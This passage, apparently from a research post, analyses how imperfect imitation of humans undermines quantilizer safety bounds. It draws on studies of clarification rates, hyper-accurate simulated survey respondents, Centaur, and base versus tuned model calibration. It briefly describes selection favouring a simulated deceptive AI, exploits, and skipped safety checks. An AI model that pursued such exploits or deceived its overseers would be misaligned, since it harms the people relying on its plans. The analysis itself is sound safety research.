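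*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post, describes a quantilizer that imitates first and then selects. The designer prompts a language model to act as a good person with a given task, draws many answers and returns the best. The post warns that stronger selection makes the chosen answer more likely to come from something non-human, such as the model playing a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant biologist. One reply points out that a quantilizer is easy to build when the training data include scores, as recorded games do, but internet text has none. Another suggests training a student model on filtered data, which would avoid drawing about 1/q answers for every decision. This would also help with safety if the filtered data came from people. If the data came from another model, the student would learn that model's errors after the filter had magnified them.

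Filtering first requires more data. Suppose players do something harmful in one game in 1,000 and those games always score best. At q = 1%, the bound on harm is 10%. A collection of 380 games has about a 32% chance of including a harmful one, which would make up a quarter of the four games kept. Otherwise, none of the four is harmful. The harmful share still averages about 10% across all the collections a designer might have gathered, but the designer has only one of them.

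A network also learns less from fewer games. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) analyzes imitating only the top fraction of recorded attempts, which discards the rest of the data. In its error bounds, the part due to limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of recordings, so keeping 1% of them makes that part about 3.2 times as large. If e grew by the same factor, filtering first would still be about 30 times better than imitating first at q = 1%, because e would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the advantage. With only four games, however, e could be close to 1, and then the bound e·C guarantees nothing.

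Longer tasks make e larger in either order, because e is measured over whole games. An imitator with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an inhuman move at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one such move over 1,000 steps.

Experiments on filtering before imitation have had mixed results, depending mostly on the amount of data. *Decision Transformer* (2021) compares networks trained on a full set of recordings with networks trained on only the best 10%. On one set of hopping data, the filtered network scored 70.6 and the full-data network scored 27.6. On Atari games, with only 1% of the available recordings as training data, the filtered network scored 2.5 at Pong and 28.5 at Breakout, while the full-data network scored 85.2 and 138.9.

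*The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier release of the collection that Carey used. That release had 211 games of pinball. Kurin and colleagues combined imitation with learning from the game's rewards. The average pinball score was 8,823 after training on all the games, 11,216 on the top half, 24,351 on the top quarter and 17,775 on the top 5%, which is about eleven games. Random moves scored 30,368, more than any of these. In the collection's other four titles, the strictest filter gave the highest score. Kanervisto and colleagues found that in Q*bert, another Atari title, an imitator of the top 5% of games did far better than an imitator of all of them, but its score dropped sharply when they kept only the best one, two or three games.

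Robotics researchers also filter demonstrations, usually by how well the operator moved rather than by a task score. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, kept the smoothest movements and got 16% higher success in a simulated benchmark with one-sixth of the data. They also show that such a filter can reduce the variety of actions in a given situation, so some compression can occur before imitation begins. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) compares filtered data with a random half of the demonstrations, which Carey's experiments did not do. This separates the effect of choosing better data from the effect of having less data. In two tasks with a robot arm, filtered data always beat the random half, but in one of them, putting a pen in a cup, training on all the data worked slightly better than filtering.

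A compromise is to train on every game, labeled with its final score, and then prompt the model for a high-scoring game. *Decision Transformer* does this and scored 106.1 at Pong with the same scarce data. For safety, though, the method resembles imitating first, because an error that is small across all games can be large among the few high-scoring ones. The model could also sometimes exceed the best score in its training data when prompted for a higher one, as in the Atari game Seaquest. Such play may lie outside the human base distribution, where the cost bound does not apply.

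### When the imitation loses good actions

If an imitator misses rare human actions, a harmful action can move into the quantilizer's top fraction. Suppose people facing a hard task find an excellent honest solution 0.9% of the time, use a harmful exploit 0.1% of the time, and otherwise do something ordinary. The honest solution scores highest, then the exploit, then the ordinary actions. With perfect imitation and q = 0.9%, the honest solution fills the top fraction exactly, so the quantilizer never uses the exploit.

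Now suppose the imitation never finds the honest solution and does something ordinary instead. It still uses the exploit exactly as often as people do, 0.1% of the time. The exploit is now at the top of the ranking, so the quantilizer uses it in 0.1/0.9, or 11%, of its decisions.

The cost bound still holds, because even with a perfect imitation it allowed the quantilizer to use the exploit 11% of the time. Honest solutions had kept actual use far below that limit, but a small imitation error is enough to raise it that high. If the imitation finds the honest solution 0.8% of the time instead of 0.9%, the honest solutions leave just enough room in the quantilizer's top fraction for the whole exploit, and the quantilizer uses it 11% of the time.

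A designer would notice that the quantilizer had become less capable, since 89% of its actions would now be ordinary. The obvious remedy is to lower q, but that raises the bound:

| q | Bound on use of the exploit | Use with a perfect imitation | Use if the imitation finds half of the honest solutions | Use if it finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 11% | 0% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
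| 0.2% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the imitation still finds half of the honest solutions, stronger selection helps because those solutions outscore the exploit. If it finds none, stronger selection makes the quantilizer use the exploit more often. The average score rises in both cases, so a designer who watches only the score cannot tell which is happening. In Carey's Hopper results, only the quantilizer with the smallest q clearly beat imitation, which might draw someone to a low q in practice.

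Filtering the human records before training avoids this failure. The top 0.9% of human records contains only honest solutions, so an imitator trained on those records might produce poor attempts at honest solutions but would have no examples of the exploit to copy.

An imitation can fail to reproduce a good human action because it lacks the ability the action requires. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post about ways of combining imitation with maximization, gives the example of a human and an AI that can both solve Sudoku puzzles, though the AI can't solve them the way a human would. If the AI imitates how the human fills in the grid, it will usually fail. A quantilizer that chooses among these attempts will usually fail too, unless q is very low, because so few of them are solutions.

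If the imitation solves one puzzle in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 1% solves at most one in 100. To solve every puzzle, it would need q = 0.01%, at which the bound on hidden harm is 10,000 times the base rate. That may not matter in Sudoku, where a wrong answer hurts nobody, but on other tasks the designer would give up nearly all of the safety margin to regain something people can do routinely.

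The post also considers other compromises. Rényi divergence is a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. At one end of the family, the measure depends only on the largest probability ratio, and penalizing it gives a quantilizer. Penalizing other measures in the family would let the AI make some ways of filling in the grid much more likely than the imitation does. The AI could then solve the puzzle, but there would be little guarantee that it did so as a human would. The post suggests that the human may also have to adapt, by doing the task in a way the AI can copy.

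Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* uses Sudoku to show how a designer could at least learn that an imitation is bad. If people always solve the puzzle and the imitator cannot, a second system that tries to tell them apart will succeed, because a Sudoku solution is easy to check. This test would not reveal the loss of an honest solution that people find only 0.9% of the time, unless someone collected enough human attempts to know how common that solution should be.

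Even a good human score does not guarantee that an imitator can copy the play that earned it. Kanervisto and colleagues recorded three people playing a Doom scenario in which the player collects medical kits to stay alive. All three got the maximum score in every recorded game, but imitators trained separately on each player's recordings averaged from 4 to 11 points, depending on the player. A filter based on human scores could not have distinguished the three sets of recordings.

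### When the imitation loses caution

Some rare human actions matter because they prevent harm. For example, a person who is unsure what an instruction means can stop and ask, and human behavior causes little harm partly because people do this at the right moments.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) measured how often a model asks for clarification when it imitates people. The researchers used conversations in which one person was giving emotional support, teaching English or asking for a charitable donation. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 was given the conversation so far and wrote the next message in the same role. People asked for clarification in 3.05% of turns when giving support, 3.77% when teaching and 0.28% when asking for donations, compared with 0%, 0.57% and 0% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4, tested only on the support conversations, asked in 0.35% of turns. These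 are old models, but the comparison is unusually direct because the people and the models were responding to the same conversations at the same points.

An imitation that never asks for clarification may lose only 3% of human behavior across all turns, but the loss is concentrated in unclear situations, because that is when people ask. Suppose that 3% of requests are ambiguous in a dangerous way, and that a person faced with one asks 99 times in 100 and guesses once. The imitation guesses every time, so in that situation it is 100 times as likely to guess as a person is. If the lost probability were spread evenly over everything else people do, each remaining action would become only about 1.03 times as likely.

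If guessing scores better than asking because it finishes the job sooner, a quantilizer with q = 10% guesses in 10% of the dangerous cases when its imitation is perfect, and in all of them when its imitation never asks. At q = 1%, it would always guess in these cases even with a perfect imitation, because guesses would fill the whole top 1%. A score that gives no credit for caution already favors guessing, and the imitation error removes whatever protection the base distribution still gave.

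Raising the overall rate of questions is not enough to fix this. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* also tests prompting GPT-3.5 to ask for clarification when necessary. The rate of questions in the support conversations rose from 0% to 1.16%, but the model's agreement with the people about when to ask was slightly worse than chance. The dangerous situation in the example would probably still not have prompted a question.

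Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar et al., 2025) found that AI assistants asked for or gave clarification in 2% of their turns, while their users did so in 6%. The gap may come from their different roles, because people who played the assistant in a comparison set of conversations also clarified in 2% of turns. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that coding agents such as Claude Code ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns, but without a rate for human programmers in the same position, we can't calculate a probability ratio.

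In at least one setting, the error makes the imitation more cautious than people are. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines a building game in which one player follows another's instructions. When an instruction such as "the previous one" could refer to more than one thing, the human builders usually went ahead without asking, while language models sometimes asked. An imitation with this error makes fewer hasty guesses than people do, which tightens the cost bound. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a quantilizer that scores actions by building progress would discard most of the extra questions.

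## Simulated people who are too accurate, or wrong in ways people are not

An imitation can leave out things people do, such as asking for clarification. Language models also give answers that few or no people would give. Some are too accurate, like the textbook answers from AI copies of survey respondents, and others are mistakes that people hardly ever make.

### The melting point of aluminum

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had models play the participants in four well-known kinds of experiment. One was the "wisdom of crowds", in which many people estimate a quantity and the middle of their guesses is often close to the truth. The researchers made up 1,500 participants by combining 500 surnames with the titles Mr., Ms. and Mx. The prompt explained that the named person could not look anything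 up and should make a best guess if unsure. The model then filled in that person's answer as a whole number.

Five of the ten questions came from Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), who had put them to 52 people for *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*. Aher and colleagues wrote the other five themselves, in case the models had seen the originals in training. Here are the median answers to the first five, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) in brackets:

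| Question | Correct answer | People | davinci, an early GPT-3 model | text-davinci-003, a later one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminum, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
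| Speed of sound in air, meters per second | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) |

A range of zero means that at least half of the simulated people gave the same answer. With text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5, that answer was exactly right on all ten questions. With GPT-4, it was also exactly right, except that the speeds of sound and light were rounded. Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion. They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old thinking about a trip to the moon. The child recalled that the moon was 238,900 miles away and worked out that driving there at 60 miles an hour would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

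Aher and colleagues suspected that the distortion came from "alignment" training, which makes models more truthful, among other things. They compared four versions of davinci that had presumably received increasing amounts of this training, and the distortion grew from version to version. But OpenAI had not published the details of these models, so some other difference between them may be responsible.

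The simulated people sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. Most of those simulated by text-davinci-002 said a dog has 38 chromosomes, when it has 78. Real people would also get this wrong, but most of them would be unlikely to give the same wrong number.

In the other three experiments, the larger models were more realistic. One was a text version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter orders participants to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks. Of 100 simulated people, 75 obeyed to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. That is a probability ratio of only about 1.15 for a plainly harmful action, and with samples this small the difference could be chance. Milgram's results were probably in the model's training data, but 75 of 100 simulated people also obeyed in a scenario the researchers invented.

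The ratio for the melting point is much harder to estimate. At least half of the simulated people answered 660, but we can't tell from the human median and range how many of the 52 participants did. If one did, the ratio is at least 26. Moussaïd and colleagues found that people's guesses usually fit a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of very high values. A lognormal curve with the median and range in the table gives exactly 660 a probability of about one in 3,000, which makes the ratio at least 1,500. The real ratio is probably far lower, because the curve doesn't account for people who know the answer.

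### Better memory and stranger mistakes

Newer models are no better at imitating human limits. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat lists of 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat lists of 20. Telling the models to imitate a human participant made no difference on this task, and reminding them that people have limited memory made only a few of them more humanlike.

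Showing GPT-5.4 the full results of five real participants made its scores more human when the results came from the same task, but results from a different memory task had little effect. As with the shifts in survey answers, the correction required human data on the specific behavior the model was imitating.

Wang and colleagues also had models condense what they read into at most four notes and answer from the notes alone. This brought the models' scores closer to people's, but the mistakes still differed. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for models reminded of human limits and 94% for models working from notes. An imitation can thus fail about as often as people do and still give the wrong probability to each particular failure.

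Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, compared 54 open-weight models with published human results on 13 psychological tasks. In one of them, the 2-back task, letters appear one after another and the participant reports a match when a letter is the same as the one two places earlier. In the Stroop task, the participant names a color and ignores a word that names a different color. The last column below is the models' rate divided by the human rate:

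| Response | People | Models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a list of nine digits correctly | 32.7% | 75.0% | 2.3 |
| Makes a mistake repeating three digits backward | 3.9% | 38.9% | 10 |
| Reports a match for an ordinary non-matching letter in the 2-back task | 7.1% | 32.8% | 4.6 |
| Answers with the conflicting word in the Stroop task | 4.2% | 37.6% | 9 |
| "Remembers" an unseen word related to the studied ones | 76.5% | 45.1% | 0.6 |

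The inhuman mistakes have larger ratios than the superhuman successes partly because they are rarer among people, so their ratios can go higher. The highest possible ratio is 3.1 for repeating nine digits and 26 for failing to repeat three digits backward.

The models also could see the digits throughout, unlike the people, so Hou and colleagues warn that the results do not measure memory capacity. A person who could see the nine digits would presumably copy them almost perfectly, which would make the models' 75% worse than human performance. The models' failures to repeat three digits backward would look even stranger, since hardly anyone makes that mistake with the list in view. In another task, the models produced an average of 19 words that were not on a visible 16-word list, while people working from memory produced about one.

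These ratios also don't describe any single imitation model. Each model gave one answer per step at temperature 0, so the percentages are averages over models and trials. If half of the models always made a certain mistake and the other half never did, the average would be 50%, although no model made it half the time. Some of the models were also very small. Among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, most of the extra Stroop errors disappeared, but the rate of false matches in the 2-back task was still 35 percentage points above the human rate. *CogBattery* also measures how models perform the tasks, not how well they imitate a person performing them, so the table only suggests which mistakes might carry over into an imitation.

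### What selection does to an inhuman mistake

Most mistakes lower the score, and a quantilizer discards low-scoring actions. The ones to worry about are those that the score misses or rewards.

Suppose people leave a necessary safety check out of one plan in 1,000, and the imitation leaves it out of one in 100. The ratio is 10, as it was for the backward digits. If the check has no effect on the score, the quantilizer omits it in one decision in 100, whatever the value of q. But if skipping the check saves time and puts those plans at the top of the ranking, a quantilizer with q = 1% skips it every time, compared with 10% of the time if the imitation were perfect.

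### Harmless and risky accuracy

Unlike these mistakes, superhuman answers usually score well, so a quantilizer will tend to choose them. Whether this is dangerous depends on how much harm those answers do.

In the cost bound for imperfect imitations, actions that humans never take contribute up to m(A0)·C/q, where C is the largest possible cost. That assumes the worst about all of them. If someone has good reason to believe that some of these actions are nearly harmless, the bound can treat them separately. Let K be the added actions with a known limit on their cost, C_K, and let U be the rest. Then:

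Cost from added actions ≤ m(K)·C_K/q + m(U)·C/q

Reciting 20 digits belongs in K, as would giving the melting point of aluminum from memory if no human had ever done so. C_K is close to zero for both, so the imitation can produce such answers all the time without noticeably increasing the expected cost. The human record provides no evidence for these answers, but anyone can compare the digits with the list or look up the melting point in a reference book. These checks only show whether the answer is correct, so a furnace designed using the melting point still needs its own safety check.

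U would include, for example, a trading strategy that depends on thousands of prices at once, that no human could have devised, and that earns more than any human strategy. Nobody has seen how it affects the rest of the market. If the imitation proposes strategies like this 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 1% uses one in every decision, so the chance of disaster is the chance that a strategy of this kind causes one.

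Greater accuracy can also make simulated people more likely to take harmful actions that real people already take. Human behavior is safe partly because most people don't know how to do much damage. Suppose that one trader in 1,000 knows how to crash the exchange, and that one in 1,000 of those would do it. The probability that a random trader would crash it is then one in a million. If the imitation's only error is to give every trader this knowledge, the probability rises to one in 1,000. At q = 1%, the upper bound on the quantilizer's probability of causing a crash rises from one in 10,000 to one in 10.

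### The case for a more competent imitation

One can reasonably argue that none of this is a defect. Aher and colleagues note that distortions can be desirable, and Wang and colleagues accept that most applications may not need to reproduce human reasoning biases. A designer who wants good plans might welcome an imitation that knows more than people do and makes fewer mistakes.

The cost bound partly supports this view. Much of the harm people do comes from errors, such as misreading a dose or forgetting a step. If people make a harmful mistake once in 1,000 tries and the imitation makes it once in 100,000, the ratio for that mistake is 0.01. If that mistake were the only source of harm, the bound would be 100 times tighter.

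An imitation that is more competent than people can also need less selection. Suppose people come up with an excellent, harmless plan 1% of the time. With a perfect imitation, a designer who wants such a plan every time has to set q to 1% or lower. If the imitation comes up with such a plan half the time, q can be 50%. If the imitation's chance of causing a disaster stays at one in a million, the upper bound on the quantilizer's chance of causing it falls from one in 10,000 to one in 500,000.

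But this benefit depends on the disaster staying that rare. If the knowledge that improves the plans also raises the probability of disaster to one in 1,000, as it did for the traders, the bound at q = 50% is one in 500. That is 20 times the bound for a perfect imitation at q = 1%, even though the selection is much weaker. Competence makes the imitation safer where harm comes from people's mistakes, but more dangerous where causing harm takes skill.

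The quantilizer always uses a novel trading strategy in this example, so it does better than the original guarantee of one in 10,000 only if the strategy causes a disaster less often than that. A tester would need about 30,000 independent trials without a disaster to be 95% confident of this from experience alone. A good understanding of how the strategy works could replace many of those trials, but people may be unable to assess a strategy that no human could have devised.

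### A model trained on human choices

Most of the models in these tests were trained to be useful assistants, not to behave like experimental subjects. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. They named the result Centaur.

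Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than its base model, Llama, did. It also predicted them better than specialized psychological models did in all but one of the experiments used for that comparison. On average, its predictions were as good as giving 64% probability to each choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama.

Binz and colleagues also let Centaur act by itself, with its own earlier choices as input. In the two-step task, a player repeatedly picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and looks for treasure there. Some people mostly repeat whatever was last rewarded. Others consider where each ship usually goes. Centaur produced runs of both kinds, as well as mixtures, in a two-peaked distribution like the human one. This is good evidence against the idea that language models always settle on a single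 strategy or always choose the cleverer one.

In a second game, the horizon task, a player chooses repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards. Centaur averaged 54.12 points with a standard deviation of 2.89, and people averaged 52.78 with a standard deviation of 2.90. Centaur's spread is almost the same as people's, but its average is 0.46 human standard deviations too high. If both distributions were normal, a score at least three standard deviations above the human average would be about four times as common for Centaur as for people. This small gap matters little unless the harm is concentrated among exceptional scores.

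In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) looked at how often Centaur made the better choice in the horizon task as the number of remaining choices changed, and did not find the human pattern. Binz and colleagues had got more human results when they compared total reward and a measure of exploration, so an imitation can evidently match people on some measures of play and not on others.

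Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur and Llama on a game in which one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap without warning halfway through. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did. But when Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched options. Llama made worse predictions but switched more like the simulated learner. The comparison used no human data, though people normally switch within several rounds.

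In the game, a model can predict a person's choices accurately and still imitate the person badly. If someone switches only once in 100 rounds, a model that always predicts a repeat will rarely be wrong, but it will never switch when it plays alone. A quantilizer that selects among whole plans needs an imitation that can generate those plans without a real person's choices to correct it at each step. If the rare switch happens when a person notices that something has gone wrong, an imitation that never switches could be dangerous.

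Centaur's training also did not give it human limits. The blog post *the human mind in software it is alive* (*ArnoldIT*, 2025) quotes a news report on tests by Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues. According to that report, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits and, when prompted to, gave reaction times of one millisecond. The commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such behavior to the lack of any basic human constraint in the model's design.

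Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialized models did. A person who followed the new order would have pressed J, so Centaur was giving probability to actions that such a person would not take. It predicted best with the original instructions, so the instructions still had some effect. Liu and Ding suggest that it relied heavily on patterns in the sequence of past choices. An imitation like that could keep predicting familiar behavior after the situation has changed and people would behave differently.

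Other critics question whether Centaur works like a human mind. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that other language models, given only information about the two-step task, fit human behavior about as well. They conclude that matching human behavior does not prove a human-like mechanism. The cost bound doesn't require such a mechanism, because it depends only on the probabilities. But a shared mechanism would be a reason to expect the match to continue in situations without human data, and the critics have weakened the case for one. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that Centaur could probably have learned inhuman behavior just as well, as long as it was regular. They also point out that nobody had tested people on the text versions of the experiments that Centaur received, so the human probabilities for those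 exact situations are unknown.

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), which favors such simulators, describes Centaur's output as often difficult to distinguish from human behavior, but calls for continual calibration against human data that the simulator has not seen. Researchers running a psychology experiment can get those data by recruiting more participants, but no participant could provide them for a plan that no human could devise.

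## Where language models put probability before and after instruction tuning

The human record doesn't include plans that no human could devise. It also has gaps where human actions are rare, because researchers would have to observe a huge number of people to find out how often those actions occur.

Developers usually train a base language model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer. The two stages misplace probability in different ways, so the choice between a base model and a tuned one affects which errors the model makes when it stands in for people.

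### How rare an action a sample of people can reveal

If people take an action with probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent observations is (1−p)^n. That chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n. So if an action never occurs in n observations, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n.

For the 1,784 people in the mega-study of AI copies, that limit is 0.17%. If each of them had made one decision in a quantilizer's task and none had caused a disaster, the upper bound on the quantilizer's chance of causing one at q = 1% would still be 17%. To lower that bound to one in 10,000, a designer would need about three million harmless decisions.

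We can estimate from a sample how much it misses. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, use the Good–Turing estimate, in which the chance that the next observation is new is about equal to the share of observations that have occurred only once. If 18 of the 1,784 people had each done something that nobody else did, about 1% of human behavior would consist of actions missing from the sample. Those actions could make up the entire top 1% that a 1% quantilizer samples from, and the estimate doesn't identify them.

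Language has many rare events of this kind. LeBrun and colleagues found that even after more than 10 million sequences of three or more tokens (words or pieces of words) from web text, the next sequence still had a significant chance of being new.

### A language with known probabilities

LeBrun and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing human language with an artificial one. They trained GPT-2 medium, a model design from 2019, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language to be learned. They could calculate the exact probability of any sentence in this language, however rare. They then trained new models on a million of its sentences and tested them on 500,000 others. For each test sentence, they computed the logarithm of m/p, the ratio of the new model's probability to the true probability.

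The new models gave most test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was greatest for the rarest ones. They did not give common sentences too much probability. By about the fifth pass through the training data, GPT-2 medium gave almost exactly the right probabilities to the sentences it had trained on, but the error on new sentences remained.

Part of this result is unavoidable. The average of log m/p over sentences drawn from the language is −KL(p‖m), which is negative for any imperfect model, so the model underestimates such sentences on average. The new finding is the extra error on rare sentences.

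LeBrun and colleagues show the size of the errors only in plots, but their perplexity figures give a rough minimum. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict as the actual text. It was 25.42 for the GPT-2 medium trained on a million sentences of the artificial language and 20.87 for one first trained on ordinary web text. On average, no model can predict the language better than the language's own probabilities do, so the first model's average error is at least the ratio between the two figures, or a factor of about 1.2 per token. Over a 20-token sentence, that compounds to a factor of about 50.

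With 30 million training sentences, perplexity fell to 21.60, which reduced the minimum error for a 20-token sentence to a factor of two. The improvement leveled off before the underestimation disappeared.

To find out where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and scored the resulting 15 million sequences. The model trained on 30 million sentences gave about the right probability to sequences with few edits and too much to those with many. Among sequences that were equally rare in the artificial language, it underestimated the probability of real sentences and overestimated that of edited ones. It also overestimated the probability of random token strings.

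A single model made both kinds of error, removing probability from rare but genuine sentences and adding it to nonsense. A designer therefore can't classify a whole model as safe or dangerous by which error it makes.

A quantilizer is also more exposed to the added probability than this test suggests, because it draws its actions from the model, whereas LeBrun and colleagues drew their test sentences from the true language. Averaged over the model's own output, log m/p equals KL(m‖p), which is never negative. So, on average, the model gives too much probability to the actions a quantilizer chooses from.

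Most nonsense would score badly and fall below the cut. The exceptions are mistakes that still work as instructions, such as an order to buy 10,000 shares instead of 1,000. If the score comes from a learned model, some gibberish may also score highly, because the model was trained on little of it.

The artificial language was probably less structured than a human one. The GPT-2 models learning it also had the same kind of architecture as the model that produced it, so their task should have been easier than learning from people. They did worse on more predictable versions of the language. If the same holds for actions, careful people who nearly always do the expected thing would be especially hard to imitate in the tail.

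### Base models compared with people

All of these models are small by current standards. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) tested somewhat larger ones, the Pythia base models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, against people's completions of 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". At least 100 people had supplied the next word for each sentence.

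When 75% of people gave a particular word, the best model assigned it a probability of only about 25%. Probabilities were about right on average for words that almost everyone or almost no one gave, but consistently too low for words in between. Larger models ranked the human answers more accurately, but models of every size assigned them too little probability.

As in the artificial language, the missing probability did not go to the common answers, but the results for rare answers differ. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) found that a small Pythia model ranked people's rarer answers too high and their common ones too low. But "rare" here means an answer given by about one person in 100, which is much more common than a typical whole sentence. By the 3/n rule, a word that none of the 100 people gave for a sentence could also have a human probability of up to 3%, so a word that only the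 model suggests may still be one people use.

Some of the gap may come from the training data rather than from poor learning. Pythia learned to predict web text, and people finishing test sentences in an experiment answer differently from people writing for the web. A quantilizer built on a base model would have the same problem, because the people who wrote the web text are not the trusted humans it is meant to imitate.

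### SimBench

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned models on a much wider range of human behavior. It combined 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries and ratings of jokes, and asked 45 models to predict how a group of people had answered each multiple-choice question.

Error was measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the human ones. This equals the amount of probability that would have to move between options to make the two match. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, and a model predicts 90% and 10%, the distance is 0.2. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, had an average distance of 0.191, so it misplaced about a fifth of the probability. The best base models got 0.283, and giving every option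 the same probability produced a distance of 0.348.

Hu and colleagues converted the distance into a score, where 0 means a model does only as well as giving every answer equal probability and 100 means a perfect match. They compared the base and tuned versions in 13 pairs of models. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew (correlation −0.94), and the base models did better on the most divisive questions. The two versions scored the same at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means that everyone agrees and 1 that the answers are evenly split. For a question with two options, this corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24.

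Tuning raised the average score by 4.72 points. Hu and colleagues estimate that the tuned models lost 1.74 points because their predictions were more concentrated and gained 6.46 points from other changes, probably including a better grasp of the instructions.

The base models' success on divisive questions may be weak evidence that they understand disagreement. A model that always gave every option the same probability would also do best where people are evenly divided, and some base models did little better than such a model. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2, compared with 16.6 for the tuned version. Centaur, the version trained on human choices in experiments, scored 8.5 and, like the base model, did better where people disagree.

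SimBench also does not measure how varied a tuned model's own answers would be. For base models, Hu and colleagues read the probability of each option directly, but they asked tuned models to state what percentage of the group would choose each option. A model can correctly state that 30% of people would choose B and still choose A every time. When Hu and colleagues read the tuned models' option probabilities directly, the scores were much worse, many of them far below zero. A quantilizer that samples answers from a tuned model in the usual way would use those worse probabilities.

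A designer could use the stated percentages as the base distribution instead, at least for a short list of options. However, the prompt asked for whole numbers, so an action that people take once in a million times has to get either 0%, which removes it, or at least 1%, which makes it at least 10,000 times too likely. With 1% or more, a 1% quantilizer would choose that action every time if it scores highest.

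A good average score would not rule out such errors. Raising the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in 1,000 adds only about 0.001 to the total variation distance. Some of the datasets are also too small to reveal the error. The lottery questions averaged only 17 answers each, far too few to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in 1,000.

The models predicted opinions better than choices, such as those in the lotteries and moral dilemmas, but a quantilizer needs predictions of choices. They did especially badly on questions about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, where even the best models were often less accurate than giving every answer equal probability. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes it harder for models to simulate disreputable attitudes. If that leads an imitation to manipulate people less often than humans do, the error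 makes a quantilizer safer, but a distance score doesn't show whether an error is toward less manipulation or more.

### How varied the answers of tuned models are

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, read the option probabilities of tuned models directly. They calculated how often two independent answers from a model to the same question would match, and divided this by how often two people's answers match. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do.

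On three large opinion surveys, three of four small tuned models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth was close to the human level. On programming problems, two of the models wrote programs more alike than people's, and the other two wrote programs less alike than people's. So instruction tuning doesn't always leave a model with too little variety.

Further training on human answers corrected both errors. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, all four models came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer answers could increase the error. The model that started closest to the human level rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

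Skobelev and colleagues also trained 20,000 very small models on two artificial languages with known probabilities. In one language, models with little training data were too varied, while most of those with more data were not varied enough. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the model's matching rate differs from the target's by at most the square root of KL(p‖m), so at a divergence of 0.01 nats, the two rates differ by at most 0.1.

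This result is reassuring about common answers, but rare ones barely affect the matching rate. An action with a probability of one in 1,000 adds only one in a million to it. A model can also put too much probability on both its few most likely answers and a long tail of nonsense. The matching rate would mostly reflect the excess on likely answers, but the scrambled sentences show that there is also too much on nonsense.

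### How reward training narrows a model

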